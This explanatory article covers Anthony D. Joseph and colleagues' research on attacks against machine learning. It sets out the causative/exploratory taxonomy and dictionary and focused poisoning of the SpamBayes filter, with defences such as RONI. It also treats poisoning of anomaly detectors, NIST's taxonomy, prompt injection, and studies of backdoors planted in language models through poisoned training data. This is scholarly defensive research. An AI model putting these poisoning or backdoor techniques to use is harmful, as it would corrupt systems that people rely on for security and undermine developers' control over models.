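# Anthony D. Joseph's work on attacks against machine learning systems

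## Anthony Joseph and the classification of attacks on learning systems

Anthony D. Joseph is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. From the mid-2000s he and a group of colleagues there studied how an attacker can mislead a computer system that learns from data, a subject now called adversarial machine learning. He earned a bachelor's and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science and a doctorate in computer science, all at MIT. His profile at CITRIS, a University of California research institute, gives his title as Chancellor's Professor. His background is in networks and distributed systems. Between 2002 and 2004 he co-wrote papers on Tapestry, a network layer for running services on a global scale, and on statistical models of wireless channels. He worked on attacks with his Berkeley colleague J. D. Tygar and their students, at first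 Marco Barreno and Blaine Nelson. Tygar chaired the committee for Barreno's doctoral thesis, and Joseph sat on it. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) thanks Joseph for close collaboration. Joseph is rarely the first author of the group's papers, and the positions in them are shared by all the co-authors.

### Training, error and stationarity

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Security engineers once wrote the rules for such programs by hand. They turned to machine learning because, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), handwritten rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. A learning system derives its rule from training data, a set of examples that usually come with the right answers attached. The fullest account of the group's framework, by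 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, writes the common procedure as a minimisation:

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is an input, y is its true label and f is a candidate rule. The loss ℓ penalizes the rule's errors on the training data. The term ρ penalizes complexity, because a complicated rule can fit the training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. The weight of this second penalty is set by λ. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest total penalty.

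A security classifier can fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless input that it flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it passes as harmless.

Minimising errors on old examples makes sense only if new inputs resemble them. Stationarity is the assumption that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Real data drift from that distribution naturally, but an attacker violates the assumption on purpose. The attacker can plant training examples that lead the learner to a bad rule or, without access to the training data, find inputs on which the finished rule fails and send many of them. Barreno and colleagues call learning when stationarity is broken "the crux of the secure learning problem".

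### What came before 2006

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the oldest theoretical result that the group cites, using a model called probably approximately correct learning. In this model a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Kearns and Li gave an attacker complete control of a fraction β of the training examples. They proved that in general the attacker can prevent success once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε), and that this bound is tight for some kinds of learner. For a target error of 5 percent, the threshold is about 4.8 percent. In the worst case, a learner that must be nearly always right can tolerate almost no corrupted data. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that not every learning system fits this model.

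In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on the inputs a classifier receives. They modelled these attacks as a game in which altering a feature of an input has a known cost for the attacker and measuring one has a known cost for the defender. For each input, their classifier computes the probability that it is the attacker's lowest-cost disguise for something harmful, and raises its estimate of harm accordingly. The method relies on the strong assumptions that the defender anticipates the attacker's changes and that the attacker plays optimally against the original classifier. If the attacker changes nothing, the new classifier misclassifies some inputs that the original classified correctly. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek added a way to find a classifier's weak points by querying it.

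There were also practical attacks on particular spam filters and intrusion detectors, but the field lacked a common way to describe how attacks differed.

### Three axes and eight classes

The 2006 paper sorted attacks along three axes, and the 2010 paper kept them with tighter definitions.

Influence concerns whether the attacker can affect the training data. A causative attack, which most researchers now call poisoning, does this to change what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits or probes the trained classifier. The main kind is evasion, in which the attacker alters a harmful input until the classifier labels it harmless.

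Attacks can be classified by security violation, the kind of damage they do. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing it to reject harmless inputs.

Specificity describes how narrowly the attacker aims, from a targeted attack on one or a few inputs to an indiscriminate attack, where any input from a broad class will do. Each axis is a spectrum, especially specificity.

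The axes are independent of one another, so they give eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrated all of them with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train the filter to block normal mail broadly |
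| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

The causative integrity case is the least obvious. Suppose a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand, he sends a harmless message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the advertisement in. The filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, however, and words that point strongly to spam are hard to make look legitimate this way. A sales pitch disguised well enough to pass the filter also may not persuade many customers.

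The table is weakest on exploratory availability attacks. In its example, the attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam campaign, and the victim receives a flood of bounce messages and angry replies. This attack can work without the filter misclassifying anything. Joseph and his co-authors conceded that attacks of this class on the learning component itself were uncommon, and guessed that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data will find easier means. They did sketch one attack on the learner, in which the attacker sends many emails with images to severely slow a filter that analyses pictures.

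The definition of an availability attack changed between the 2006 and 2010 papers. In 2006 it meant an attack that caused so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system became useless. This made the category broader than integrity attacks and left the two overlapping. Barreno's 2008 thesis linked availability attacks to false positives, and the 2010 paper kept that link but qualified it with "usually". The change gave each violation its own characteristic error, which the authors needed to assign costs to them.

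The description of exploratory attacks also changed. In 2006, they aimed to discover information about the learner's state, by probing it or through offline analysis. In 2010, the emphasis was on exploiting the learner's mistakes.

### The two games

The 2010 paper restates the classification as two games between an attacker and a defender. The game for exploratory attacks runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure, H.
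2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A_E, for generating the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. A training set X comes from a fixed distribution P_T, and the defender's procedure turns it into a classifier, f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure takes whatever it can learn of X and f and produces a new distribution, P_E. A set E of inputs comes from that distribution.
5. Both players incur costs, which are the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over the inputs in E. The cost C depends on the input, the label that the classifier gave it and its true label.

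In the game for causative attacks, the attacker also chooses a second procedure, A_T, which determines the training distribution P_T. Everything else stays the same. The attacker therefore influences both f and the inputs that test it.

In 2006, James Newsome and colleagues published an attack on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms. The attack is an example of the causative game. Polygraph's conjunction learner looked for features that all the malicious training samples shared, and raised an alarm only when every one of them was present. The attacker chose an A_T that added meaningless features to every malicious training sample, and an A_E that left those features out of the worms sent afterwards. Polygraph let these worms pass because they lacked features it had learned to require.

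The influence axis determines the game's structure, specifically whether the attacker can choose A_T. The security violation and specificity axes determine the costs. In an integrity attack, false negatives have a high cost to the defender, while in an availability attack, false positives do. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. For simplicity, Joseph and his coauthors assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they said that their argument does not depend on this.

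They also described a repeated version, in which costs accumulate and both players remember earlier rounds. They did not solve the general games or derive a best strategy for either side. The formalism is mostly useful because anyone who describes an attack in these terms has to state what the attacker controls, what he knows and which errors benefit him. It is also pessimistic about timing, since the defender commits to a procedure first and the attacker may respond to the finished classifier. Dalvi and colleagues had put the defender a step ahead.

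### Positions on robustness, and the defences of 2006

The 2006 paper assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which is a standard assumption in security. The 2010 paper repeated this assumption and added that the attacker often knows something about the training data as well. When Joseph and his coauthors were unsure of an attacker's abilities, they preferred to overestimate them, but they allowed for limits imposed by a particular setting. For instance, if people carefully label the training data by hand, an attacker may be able to insert messages but not control their labels.

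Their other general position is that making an algorithm robust to the worst case usually makes it less effective on average. The two positions are in tension, because a designer who overestimates the attacker gives up everyday accuracy for protection that may never be needed.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify three families of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. Adversarial training adds disguised inputs with their correct labels to the training data, randomized smoothing takes the most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification proves properties of the classifier mathematically. They report that all three trade accuracy for robustness and add computation. They also describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples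 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Overestimating the attacker is therefore sensible when testing a system, but less useful for predicting what will happen to it.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed three main defences. They called this part of their paper "speculative work" and left it to future research to determine whether any of the defences worked. The paper works through only one analysis of an attack, which bounds the effort needed to skew a simple outlier detector.

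Regularization, meant to counter causative attacks, is the λ term in the formula above. A heavier penalty on complicated rules smooths the result and removes intricacies that an attacker might exploit. Regularization can also encode expert knowledge, so that the learner relies less on data that somebody may have tampered with, but untampered data then have less influence too.

Randomization was meant to defend against targeted attacks, which depend on which side of the classifier's boundary a particular input falls. Placing the boundary somewhat randomly makes an attacker with imperfect feedback do more work. It also raises the ordinary error rate, and Joseph and his coauthors left open how much randomness to use.

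Joseph and his coauthors proposed hiding information to defend against exploratory attacks. An attacker who does not know the training data or the features in use has a harder time finding the system's decision boundary. But they doubted how much secrecy would achieve, since an attacker with any knowledge of the problem can guess at much of the training data. They also suggested feeding the attacker false information, for example by making it look as though the system would miss a certain intrusion, and then watching for anyone who tried it.

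By 2010 the group had become less enthusiastic about using randomization to hide a classifier from probes, and thought it would suit only a small number of situations. Noise has since proved useful for a different purpose, in randomized smoothing, which gives provable guarantees against small changes to an input. Secrecy has been less effective. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that see only a classifier's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade it.

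### The scheme against NIST's taxonomy

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. This edition treats predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The OECD's entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), in a register of AI policies, still referred to this edition in May 2026.

NIST keeps the influence axis almost whole but drops the terms "causative" and "exploratory". It divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. Training-time attacks are poisoning, and deployment-time attacks include evasion and attacks on privacy. NIST also looks beyond data to attackers who alter a model's parameters or the learning algorithm's source code, neither of which the Berkeley scheme covers. Backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger during training and later presents an input that contains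 it, fit the Berkeley scheme fairly well. They require control over both training and test data, which the causative game already gives the attacker.

The terms integrity and availability are still used, but with wider meanings. An integrity violation now covers any output that serves the attacker's ends, whereas the 2010 paper used the term for false negatives. An availability breakdown covers any loss of timely and reliable access, including through energy-latency attacks, which feed a model inputs that make it consume excessive computation. The hypothetical attack that overloads a filter with images belongs to the same family, so the category with the fewest examples in the 2010 table now includes real attacks.

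Specificity has survived less well as an independent axis. For poisoning, NIST largely merges it with the type of violation. Attacks that degrade a model across the board count as availability poisoning, and attacks on a few chosen samples count as integrity violations. If an attacker trains a spam filter to block one competitor's message, the Berkeley scheme classifies this as a targeted availability attack, while NIST's definitions would make it targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation. The older scheme describes this case better, because the harm is that mail never arrives. The meaning of "targeted" has also changed for evasion. It now means that the attacker chooses which wrong class the input is assigned to, a choice that did not exist with only two classes.

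The Berkeley threat model included the attacker's knowledge but did not use it as an axis for classifying attacks. NIST does, with a range from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none. NIST studies white-box attacks to test systems against the worst case, and the Berkeley group gave much the same reason for overestimating the attacker.

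The largest gap is privacy. NIST counts it as a third kind of violation, which includes attacks that reconstruct training data, determine whether a given record was in that data, or extract the model itself. Joseph and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that a classifier's boundary might reveal confidential facts about its training data, and in 2010 they listed leaks of personal information as a direction for research. But their games cannot represent privacy violations, because they define damage by the labels the classifier assigns. An attacker who extracts private information from a filter that makes no errors therefore counts as doing no damage. The 2006 description of exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information about the learner was closer to NIST's privacy category than the definition that replaced it.

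It is hard to say how much of NIST's scheme came from Berkeley's. The NIST report cites the Berkeley group's experiments on spam filters and network detectors, but not its two classification papers. It names work by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli and by Octavian Suciu and colleagues as earlier frameworks. Integrity and availability are also old terms in computer security, so NIST could have taken them from elsewhere. The report's history of the field is not always reliable. It lists Kearns and Li's theorem among the first instances of evasion, although the theorem concerns corrupted training data.

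Generative models raise a different problem for the scheme. NIST adds a fourth violation for them, misuse, in which a user gets around a developer's restrictions on a model's output. The attacker may be the person typing, and may want the system to work well on a task it should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read for someone else. This works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Both attacks can still be classed as exploratory on the influence axis, since neither changes the training data. The cost function is harder to apply, because it compares a classifier's label with the true one, and a paragraph of generated text has no single true label. The 2010 paper covered only two-class problems and left systems with more classes or real-valued outputs to future work.

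## Poisoning the SpamBayes spam filter

In 2008 the Berkeley group tried causative attacks on a working program, SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno, Joseph and six others, described two ways of training the filter to block legitimate mail and proposed two defences. Two other popular filters, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, used much the same learning method, though in SpamAssassin it was one of several components.

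### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and works out a raw spam score for each word w from the training data:

P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [ N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w) ]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham (legitimate) messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of spam and ham messages that contain the word w. The formula compares the share of spam containing the word with the share of ham containing it. A word scores 0 if it occurs only in ham and 1 if it occurs only in spam.

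Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, so SpamBayes smooths them by mixing in a prior guess, x:

f(w) = [ s / (s + N(w)) ] x + [ N(w) / (s + N(w)) ] P_S(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the guess x. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word seen in a single spam message scores 0.75 instead of 1. The guess affects the score less as the word appears in more messages.

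To judge a whole message E, the filter takes up to 150 words with the scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ( −2 Σ log f(w) )

I(E) = [ 1 + H(E) − S(E) ] / 2

Here n is the number of words used, and the function χ²₂ₙ gives the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom is no larger than the value in brackets. SpamBayes calculates S(E) the same way as H(E), but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). Many low-scoring words push H towards 0, and many high-scoring words push S towards 0. Ham therefore gets a score I near 0, spam gets a score near 1, and a message with strong evidence both ways gets a score near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure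 in between.

Nelson and colleagues considered ham marked unsure nearly as bad as ham marked spam. If the mail program moves unsure messages to a separate folder, the user has to search there for real mail. If it leaves them in the inbox, the user has to read the unsure spam.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can poison SpamBayes only if the victim trains it on the attacker's mail. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption. They imagined an organisation that filters everyone's mail with SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everything that arrives. They also restricted the attacker by assuming that he can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and that the victim always trains on his messages as spam.

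The second restriction is realistic because the messages are spam, and anyone sorting them by hand would label them that way. Careful labelling therefore doesn't prevent the attack, which works with correct labels. An attacker who could plant messages labelled as ham in the training data would have more options, including getting spam into the inbox.

Correct labels do harm because SpamBayes treats every word in a spam message as evidence of spam. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a certain word appears in 20 of the ham and 1 of the spam. Its raw score is

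(5,000 × 1) / (5,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 20) ≈ 0.05

The attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, about 1 percent of the enlarged training set. There are now 5,101 spam messages, and 102 of them contain it:

(5,000 × 102) / (5,000 × 102 + 5,101 × 20) ≈ 0.83

A word that strongly indicated legitimate mail now indicates spam. Smoothing hardly helps, because the word has appeared in 122 messages and the prior guess has little weight. Scores for common words change much less. The score of a word found in 1,000 legitimate and 200 spam messages would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23, so most of the damage comes through rarer words.

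### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues noted that adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word. Nobody can send such a message, but the group simulated it as an upper limit.

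They compared it with two practical versions, which they called dictionary attacks. One used the 98,568 words of Aspell, an English spelling dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

The test data came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a set of 92,189 emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the group started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of ham. The Aspell attack did less damage because a spelling dictionary lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The simulated upper limit soon caused the filter to mark all ham as spam.

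These attacks do not help spam past the filter. A spammer gains only when the user gives up on SpamBayes and switches it off.

The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged. When attack messages were 2 percent of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. By that arithmetic, an Aspell attack message was more than 300 times as long as an average email, and a simple length limit would have stopped it. Nelson and colleagues replied that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, and that attackers could adjust to size checks. They chose not to pursue that arms race, so the experiments show more about how sensitive the scoring method is than about how easily an attack would succeed against a mail system with ordinary safeguards.

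### The focused attack

The focused attack needs far fewer words because it targets one message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to stop a client from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the client spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After the filter retrains on this spam, it is more likely to block the real bid.

To test this, the group picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of a target with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

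The attack is effective even when the attacker guesses only some of the words, because the scores of those words rise a lot while the scores of the others barely fall. In the worked example above, the score of a word the attacker left out would drop only from 0.048 to 0.047, because there would be more spam that doesn't contain it.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

The group's main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures how training on a message affects the filter and ignores what the message looks like. In a small trial in 2008, RONI perfectly separated dictionary attack messages from ordinary spam. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues tested a more careful version.

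1. The defender starts with an initial training set, in this case about 1,000 messages, and sets aside 50 of them at random for calibration.
2. From the rest, the defender draws three pairs of samples. Each pair has 100 messages for training and 100 with known labels for a quiz.
3. For each pair, the defender trains one filter on the training sample and a second on the same sample plus the candidate message.
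4. Both filters classify the quiz messages. The defender averages the change in correctly classified ham over the three pairs, and does the same for spam.
5. The defender repeats the test with the calibration messages to learn how much an ordinary message shifts the results. If either change for the candidate is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median, the defender rejects it.

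The test is sensitive because the samples are small. One message added to 100 makes up about 1 percent of the training data, the same share as a whole dictionary attack in the earlier experiment.

RONI rejected every dictionary attack message. It also wrongly rejected 2.8 percent of ordinary ham and 3.1 percent of ordinary spam. With no attack under way, RONI lowered the share of ham classified correctly from 97 to 95 percent but raised the share of spam caught from 80 to 87 percent. Some non-attack training messages apparently make SpamBayes less accurate.

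The results against focused attacks were much worse. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes still labelled as ham when attack messages made up 1 percent of the training data. For focused attacks, the share covers only the targeted messages.

| Attack | Labelled ham without RONI | Labelled ham with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, simulated upper limit | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet | 47% | 95% |
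| Dictionary, Aspell | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught 7 percent of focused attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 percent when he knew them all. RONI can detect only damage that affects the quiz messages. A dictionary attack harms nearly all legitimate mail, including those messages, but a focused attack harms one future email that may resemble nothing in the quiz. RONI catches more attack messages when the attacker guesses more words, because a longer list overlaps more with other mail. A larger quiz would probably help only if it included messages like the target.

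The focused attacks in the table also did more damage than the 2008 attacks, with fewer attack messages. The inboxes were a fifth of the size, which may be part of the reason. Fewer of the target's words would have appeared in earlier ham, so the attacker had less evidence to overcome.

RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold, though the group had not optimised the code or run it in parallel. Barreno and colleagues warned that it could reject a new type of spam that the user had labelled correctly, which would slow the filter's learning. They left open whether RONI's benefits outweighed these drawbacks in practice.

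### Moving the thresholds

The other defence accepted the poisoned scores and tried to adjust for them. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike. If spam still scored higher than ham, new thresholds could separate them. The defender trains a filter on half of the training data, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold t

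g(t) = N_S,<(t) / [ N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t) ]

N_S,<(t) is the number of spam messages scoring below t, and N_H,>(t) is the number of ham messages scoring above it. In one version, the defender sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95.

With this defense, the filter never marked ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even when the attack was only 1 percent of the training data. This is probably because the formula requires spam scoring too low to outnumber ham scoring too high by 19 to 1 at the upper threshold. After an attack has raised the scores of a lot of ham, only a very high threshold meets that condition, and most spam scores below it too. The user then has to check nearly all the spam by hand and gets little benefit from the filter, as the spammer intended.

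### Support vector machines

SpamBayes is easy to analyse because it scores each word separately. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a more sophisticated classifier in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine draws the boundary between two classes to leave a wide margin on either side. Nelson, the first author of the SpamBayes paper, had by then moved from Berkeley to Tübingen.

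The attack used calculus to find how moving a poisoned training example would change the classifier's errors, then moved the example step by step in the direction that increased them most. The group tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they showed, one poisoned image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Results varied a good deal between runs, partly because the training sets were small.

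This attacker is stronger than the one who attacked SpamBayes because he knows the training data and chooses the poisoned example's label. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that he might not control the labels in a spam filter, where users supply them.

### Poisoned language models

Language models learn to predict text from enormous collections, much of them from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so a version of the contamination assumption is easy to justify. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted a backdoor that made a model produce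 gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In separate tests, the researchers gave finished models further training, known as fine-tuning, on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the set.

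SpamBayes usually behaves differently, because more ordinary mail weakens the attack. In the worked example, with ten times as much ordinary mail in the same proportions, the word's raw score after the 101 attack messages would be 0.36 instead of 0.83. But if a word never appears in ordinary mail, a few attack messages will give it a high spam score however large the inbox is. A backdoor phrase is similar, because clean text contains little evidence against what the attacker teaches the model about it. This may partly explain the 2025 result, but the study did not test it. Souly and colleagues pointed instead to evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples.

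Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. The study did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It considered poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

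RONI relies on the same order of events, but it would take far too much computation here because it would require retraining a language model for each document. It would also miss the backdoor if the test set did not contain the backdoor phrase, just as it missed the focused attack when the test set did not contain the competitor's bid.

Developers can instead screen the content of training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in a deliberate stress test at Anthropic that data could pass such screening and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Nobody deployed the resulting models, and Anthropic also uses other defences.

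Filtering training data can also fall short when there is no attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reported that removing fine-tuning examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. For two traits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

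In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem for any method that tests training examples separately, which is that clean data can activate a poison that does almost nothing alone. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples poisoned to make it answer in German when the prompt contained a particular name, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent. Similarly, in a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean images raised the backdoor's success on digits the researchers had never poisoned from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

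Their proposed explanation involves regularization, which the Berkeley group had suggested in 2006 as a defence. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the behaviour. Regularization favours the task. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule that out and leave the trigger. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

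L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) ]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with a much smaller than c. With a set to 50 and c to 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. These values are illustrative, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 percent is weak evidence for the explanation.

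RONI adds each candidate to some clean data, but only one at a time. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, so testing any one of them would probably have found nothing. SpamBayes is simpler because each attack message raises the scores of its words, and more ordinary mail in the same proportions only dilutes the effect.

The evidence so far comes from that digit classifier and two small language models, all fine-tuned on data the researchers constructed. The kind of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean examples in the German experiment with general instructions and answers, the backdoor did not appear.

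## Poisoning detectors of abnormal network traffic

The Berkeley group's attacks on SpamBayes made the filter block good mail. The group also studied causative integrity attacks, which train a system to overlook something harmful. It tested these on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag whatever departs from it. A network's anomaly detector typically learns from unlabeled live traffic and has to keep retraining as traffic changes, so anyone who can send traffic can add to its training data.

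### A sphere that follows its data

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analysed a very simple detector as an illustration, not as the state of the art. It treats each event as a point in space and counts it as normal if it falls inside a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the training points. The detector retrains only on points it has accepted, so an attacker cannot plant training data far outside the sphere.

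The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point outside the sphere. He knows the algorithm and the sphere's current position, and in this model he supplies all the new data. His best move is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to his goal. The detector accepts them, the average shifts, and the sphere moves towards the goal. He then repeats this from the new position.

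The attacker's early points stay in the average and make the centre harder to move later. Suppose he has 100 points and the detector has no other data. Placing 50 in each of two rounds moves the centre 1.5 radii, while placing 1 in the first round and 99 in the second moves it 1.99. With three rounds, his best split is 1, 9 and 90, which moves it 2.8 radii, and with a hundred rounds of one point each he can move it about 5.2. An attacker with fewer rounds therefore needs more points to move the centre the same distance.

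A real detector would start with some normal data. If it has N points before the attack, the attacker needs at least

M* ≥ N(e^D − 1)

points to move the centre by D radii, however long he takes. With 1,000 initial points and a goal that requires a shift of two radii, that is at least 6,389 points.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, credit this analysis to Nelson and Joseph and give a short proof. The k-th attack point is one of N + k points, so it moves the centre by at most 1/(N + k) of a radius. Over M attack points, these steps add up to at most ln(1 + M/N) radii, which implies the bound.

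They called the result surprisingly optimistic, and objected that it depends on the detector keeping all its data forever. Such a detector also adjusts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining. If it instead keeps a fixed window of N points, each new point replaces an old one, and every attack point can move the centre by a full 1/N of a radius. The attacker's cost then grows in proportion to the distance. For N = 1,000, the two formulas give:

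| Shift in the centre | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Changing which old point the detector discards does not solve the problem. Discarding one at random gives the same result on average, and discarding the oldest is no safer. Discarding the point nearest to the new one keeps the window varied, but when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with a window of 100 points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. When the data had many dimensions, the centre moved even faster than under the other rules.

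Harmless traffic does protect the detector. If the attacker controls a share ν of the incoming points, he can shift the centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The further the centre has moved, the more strongly the harmless points pull it back, until the two effects balance. An attacker with a third of the traffic can shift the centre by at most half a radius on average, and he would need two thirds to approach two radii. This assumes that harmless traffic stays centred where it was at the start. Kloft and Laskov also considered a defender who stops retraining when false positives rise, since a sphere that has moved too far begins to exclude normal traffic. They found that this also greatly weakens the attack, and their experiments with real web traffic and recorded exploits agreed with the theory.

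### Finding floods in a backbone network

The group's larger study was of a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot published in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector looks for unusual volumes of traffic, such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a target to make it unavailable. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to poison the detector, and *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a defence. Joseph co-wrote both papers. The study also fills a chapter of Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), whose committee Joseph chaired.

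A flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another. An operator wants to watch each flow, but the readily available measurements are totals for each link, and many flows share a link. A flood in one flow can easily go unnoticed in these totals.

The detector gets around this with principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few directions that hold most of the variation in a set of data. Each measurement is a list of traffic volumes, one per link. After subtracting the averages, PCA finds the direction along which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the network the group studied, four directions captured most of the variation, because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. The detector splits each new measurement x into a part that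 these directions explain and a remainder. It raises an alarm when

‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the average measurement, P keeps only the remainder, and Q is a threshold that the detector computes from the training data.

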